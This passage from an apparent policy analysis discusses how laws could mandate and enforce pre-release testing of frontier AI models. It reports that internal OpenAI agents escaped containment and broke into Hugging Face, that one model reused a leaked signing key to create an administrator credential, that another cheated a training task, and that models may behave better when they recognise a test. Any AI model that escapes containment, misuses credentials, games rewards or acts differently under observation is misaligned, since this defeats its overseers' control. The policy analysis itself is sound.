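|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

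The software tests already had generous limits, so there was little to gain from raising them. HealthBench scores barely changed with about 600 times as many tokens. A regulator therefore can't know in advance which tests need a bigger budget. Newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets, so a fixed low limit may understate a model's ability by more each year.

These gains may overstate what an attacker would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, and an attacker might not know which answer to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they didn't. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems, and none of the benchmarks measures how much a model helps with CBRN weapons.

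The evidence from hacking tests is stronger. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Reviewers quoted a price of $50 per million tokens for Mythos 5.1, at which 100 million tokens would cost $5,000. Even the lone attacker in Amazon's chemical and biological scenarios, who had $7,500, could afford that.

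Developers often don't disclose enough about elicitation for outsiders to judge their effort. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about it for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned none. Those five may have used good methods without reporting them, but a regulator couldn't assume so.

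The form of a test can also change its result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), switching the same questions between multiple choice and open answers changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Splitting a task into parts and combining the answers made a Claude Opus model more sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user) by 16.8 points but made Llama 4 less so by 18.8 points, so no standard correction could fix both results.

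A law could require developers to report the question format they used and scores at several token budgets. Testing would continue until the score levelled off or the budget matched the one available to the attacker in the scenario. Suppose a model scored 30% with 1 million tokens and 42% with 10 million. If another tenfold increase brought the same gain, it would score 54% with 100 million. An official with a threshold of 50% should ask for the 100-million-token run before approving the model.

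### When a result goes out of date

A model can pass a sound test and become dangerous later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system tested with restricted access may pose different risks once it has more powerful tools or different users. Suppose Northgate's chatbot passes its biology test, and three months later Northgate connects it to DNA design software and a robotic laboratory. The model's weights haven't changed, so a law that counts only retraining as a modification would not require another test.

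A better law would list the events that require one:

- The developer trains the model further or combines it with another model.
- The model gets new tools, more memory or more freedom to act without approval.
- The developer removes a safeguard or opens a restricted model to the public.
- Someone finds a serious jailbreak or a much better way to elicit the model's abilities.
- A fixed period, such as six months, passes without a full test.

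The last two triggers matter because people keep finding better ways to use an old model, even if its developer leaves it alone.

Developers could avoid retests by making many small changes. If a law requires a retest after a rise of 5 points, Northgate could release ten updates that each add 2 points, for a total rise of 20, without triggering one. Measuring the rise from the last fully tested version solves this problem, because the third update would bring it to 6 points and trigger a retest.

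The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, relies partly on officials' judgement. It would let the new Under Secretary order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for instance after a safety incident or to check an earlier finding. This could catch changes that nobody thought to list as triggers for a test, but only if the Under Secretary hears about them. Fixed triggers are more reliable but would cause some unnecessary tests. A cheap screening test after each listed event, with a full test only if the result has changed, would limit the cost.

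### Weights that anyone can change

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, strip out the safeguards, train the model on new data and run it where nobody can monitor its use. James Zhang stresses that the developer can't undo the release. If officials wrongly pass an open-weight model, a later order may stop the developer from distributing more copies but won't remove the existing ones.

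Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover any model made by modifying a banned model's weights, and later models trained substantially on the banned model's outputs. They would also bind people who knew about the order and worked with the developer. Such an order could stop a large cloud company from hosting the model for the developer, but it would do little about an anonymous user with a private copy.

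Officials could reduce this risk by testing the version the developer plans to publish and also versions an attacker could make from the weights. To make these, testers would remove the model's refusals and train it further on relevant material. A law could also require a period of public access through the developer's servers before the weights are released, so that people could find problems while the developer can still fix them. But testers can't try every later modification, so the threshold for open weights should probably be stricter.

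A stricter threshold would block more open models, including some that help researchers and defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model on its own machines to respond, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). It didn't have to send sensitive evidence to another AI company or ask for permission to analyse the attack.

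### Harm before release

A release condition does not constrain a model its developer never plans to release. According to OpenAI (2026), the research model that drove most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype never meant for the public.

The model also had less protection than a public one because OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI's technical report found that those safeguards would have recognized the incident as unsafe. On July 19, in a separate test, another internal model found a signing key that agents had left behind in an earlier escape and used it to create a new administrator credential, which made its own escape easier, according to Axios.

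The harm came from the testing itself, so a law that requires additional dangerous tests could cause more of these incidents unless it also requires secure conditions. The security requirement should apply from the first dangerous test, which may happen months before anyone decides to release the model. The law could also require developers to pass a short evaluation before giving a new model access to their code, credentials or the open internet.

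Reporting rules can miss the same incidents. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require reports of loss of control only when it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Read literally, this wording would exempt the break-in that the bill cites as an example of the danger.

The FRONTIER Act does better here because its emergency orders can restrict development and internal use, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks that arise from using a model internally. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows a reporting exemption for designed evaluations where a model deceives its developer, but none for loss of control or stolen weights. This distinction seems sensible. Testers set up situations in which a model might deceive them, so reporting every case would give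 officials too many expected results to review. Testers don't plan for a model to break into another company, so a report of that would tell officials about something unexpected.

### Reasons not to look

A developer that loses money when it finds a danger has a reason not to look very hard. Suppose Northgate thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. A quick test would catch a dangerous model half the time, and a thorough one would catch it 90% of the time. If a block would cost $200 million, choosing the thorough test raises Northgate's expected loss by

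$$0.10 \times (0.90 - 0.50) \times \$200\text{ million} = \$8\text{ million}$$

A law could punish developers that release a dangerous model after a poor test. If outsiders would discover the danger 30% of the time, the penalty would have to be at least

$$\frac{\$8\text{ million}}{0.10 \times 0.40 \times 0.30} \approx \$667\text{ million}$$

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation would add to the cost of being caught, but Northgate may still be tempted to run the quick test. Making an honest finding cheaper would also help. If it led to a short repair delay costing $20 million, the necessary penalty would fall to about $67 million.

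The June shutdown may have made companies warier of cooperating. It began with a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, and the next partner to find a flaw may hesitate to tell officials. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, an anonymous expert in cyber law asked why a developer would work with the government if it believed inaccurate tests could lead to such aggressive action. No company has publicly stopped cooperating for this reason, and Anthropic promised the government more access afterwards.

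Outside auditors can also have weak incentives to be careful. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed independent verification organization from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Because this immunity would cover ordinary carelessness, keeping auditors careful would depend mostly on the threat of losing their licence. Without some protection, however, firms might refuse to audit such dangerous products.

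#### Protecting people who report problems

American aviation regulators generally don't penalize pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake through a confidential system, and the reports help prevent accidents. An AI law could similarly promise not to fine a developer for a bad test result that it reports within, say, 72 hours. The developer would still face penalties for hiding the result or releasing the model anyway.

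This protection should cover the report but not any harm the model later causes. In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) accepts that following federal rules should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law.

Employees may know that a test was weak or that a manager left out a bad result. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of a federal law to write, because Congress can copy the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the Dodd–Frank Act or California's SB 53. Deciding which reports to protect is harder. If the law protects only reports of "severe risk" without defining the term, employees have to guess whether they are protected. Trahan's summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower protection. Congress could protect any employee who reports a reasonable belief that a required test was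 misleading, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

#### Training for the test

A developer that knows a test's questions can train its model to pass without making it safer. This can happen by accident. Axios reported that in one OpenAI training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for success even though it had cheated.

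Hidden questions can show whether a model's safe behavior on published questions carries over to others. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 5 of 100 published questions but on 30 of 100 hidden ones of similar difficulty. It has probably learned to avoid giving dangerous help on the published questions in particular, so officials should base their decision on the hidden ones. They would have to replace the hidden questions regularly, because a developer that runs the test on its own servers can record them. Even new questions can give misleading results if a model recognizes a test from its general style and behaves better during it.

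### Appealing against secret evidence

Hidden questions also make it harder for a developer to show that a test was wrong, and classified evidence makes it harder still. In its first statement on the June shutdown, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the company worked with the government instead of going to court. As a result, no judge examined the evidence in a case brought by Anthropic.

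Appeals can correct many wrongful blocks, but they can also release dangerous models. In the example at the start of this section, officials flagged 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones. If an independent team retested all of them with the same error rates, only about one safe model would remain blocked, and 0.8 of the 4 dangerous models would be cleared.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" at a hearing. The bill allows classified annexes in reports to Congress, but its hearing rules don't mention classified evidence. If the main evidence against a model came from the NSA's secret benchmark, the Secretary would apparently have to share secrets with people who lack clearances, leave out that evidence, or dispute what the clause means.

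Courts have dealt with similar conflicts. President Obama had ordered a company called Ralls to give up wind farm projects near a naval site, and in 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it. That right helps little when the important evidence is classified. Britain sometimes appoints a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who can challenge the secret evidence but generally can't discuss it with the client after seeing it.

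For AI, the advocate would need a technical expert with a security clearance, because a lawyer alone couldn't tell whether a test for nuclear risks was sound. The law could also require an unclassified summary of the kind of danger officials had found, how many times they had repeated the test and what change would satisfy them. A judge could read the full evidence in private. The developer would still be at a disadvantage, because the people who understand its model best might never see the answers that led to the decision against it.

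### Models from countries without the rule

A US law could block an American model while a foreign developer released a similar one. Anthropic made this point as part of its complaint in June, when it found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5. If Anthropic is right, removing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

A domestic block can still give defenders time to prepare when the American model is ahead. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If the gap is nine months, blocking a dangerous American model could give defenders about nine months to repair software, improve DNA screening or stockpile medicines. Extending the block beyond the gap adds little protection, and the gap may be narrower in some subjects than in others.

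The law could also cover foreign companies that do business in the United States. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a large enough model. Officials could fine a foreign company with American offices or customers, or stop American cloud firms from hosting its model. They would have much less influence over a laboratory that posted its weights online from an uncooperative country.

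Officials can still test such a model after its release, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. Hospitals, power companies and DNA suppliers could learn from the results what to prepare for, and officials could use them to help decide whether blocking a similar American model still served any purpose. That decision needs care, because a foreign release could otherwise become an automatic excuse for every later release. A new model may be easier to use or better at a different step, even if its overall score is the same.

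### Starting before the methods are settled

In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published the most direct challenge to mandatory testing on these points. In it, Fatima Faisal Khan responds to an OpenAI proposal that would require CAISI to test the most capable models before release but would not let it block them. Khan objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even CBRN capability. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop these methods later with help from the companies it would test.

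OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan is especially worried that Congress could do this immediately, while the tests might take years to develop, and that neither the state nor the federal system would work in the meantime.

OpenAI proposes that institutions should be able to update their standards as they learn from new evidence. The company would also delay the mandatory tests until CAISI had enough expertise and staff. Khan agrees with the aim but thinks frequent revisions give the companies with the most technical knowledge repeated chances to influence the rules. Each change to binding rules would also need public consultation and written reasons, which slows revision.

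The critique is stronger for loss of control than for CBRN weapons. Researchers disagree about the best way to test for CBRN risks, but they have usable methods, such as the criteria that Gupta and colleagues set in advance. The outcome still depends heavily on which rule a law adopts. Under their full criteria, the model provided material uplift only for radiological weapons, but a law that used only their graders' expert-level ratings could have blocked the model on more grounds.

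An interim standard can therefore be wrong in either direction, and revising it later won't recall weights already published. But waiting for agreement is also risky, because developers keep releasing models and deciding for themselves which are safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. So an interim law could let officials act on a clear and repeated finding of danger, and have them record every other result as "no danger found". It could also leave state laws in place until the federal tests are working, and give each interim standard an expiry date so that officials have to defend or replace it.

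Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when testers run out of time. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Suppose CAISI fails to finish testing 30 of the 100 models in the earlier example, and those 30 are no more or less dangerous than the rest. On average, 1.5 dangerous models would be released untested, and the test would miss another 0.7 of the remaining 3.5. In total, 2.2 dangerous models would be released, more than twice as many as if CAISI had tested all 100. Holding back all 30 until CAISI caught up would delay 28.5 safe models. Khan instead suggests a time-limited extension, which would give testers a chance to finish without letting slow testing block a model indefinitely.
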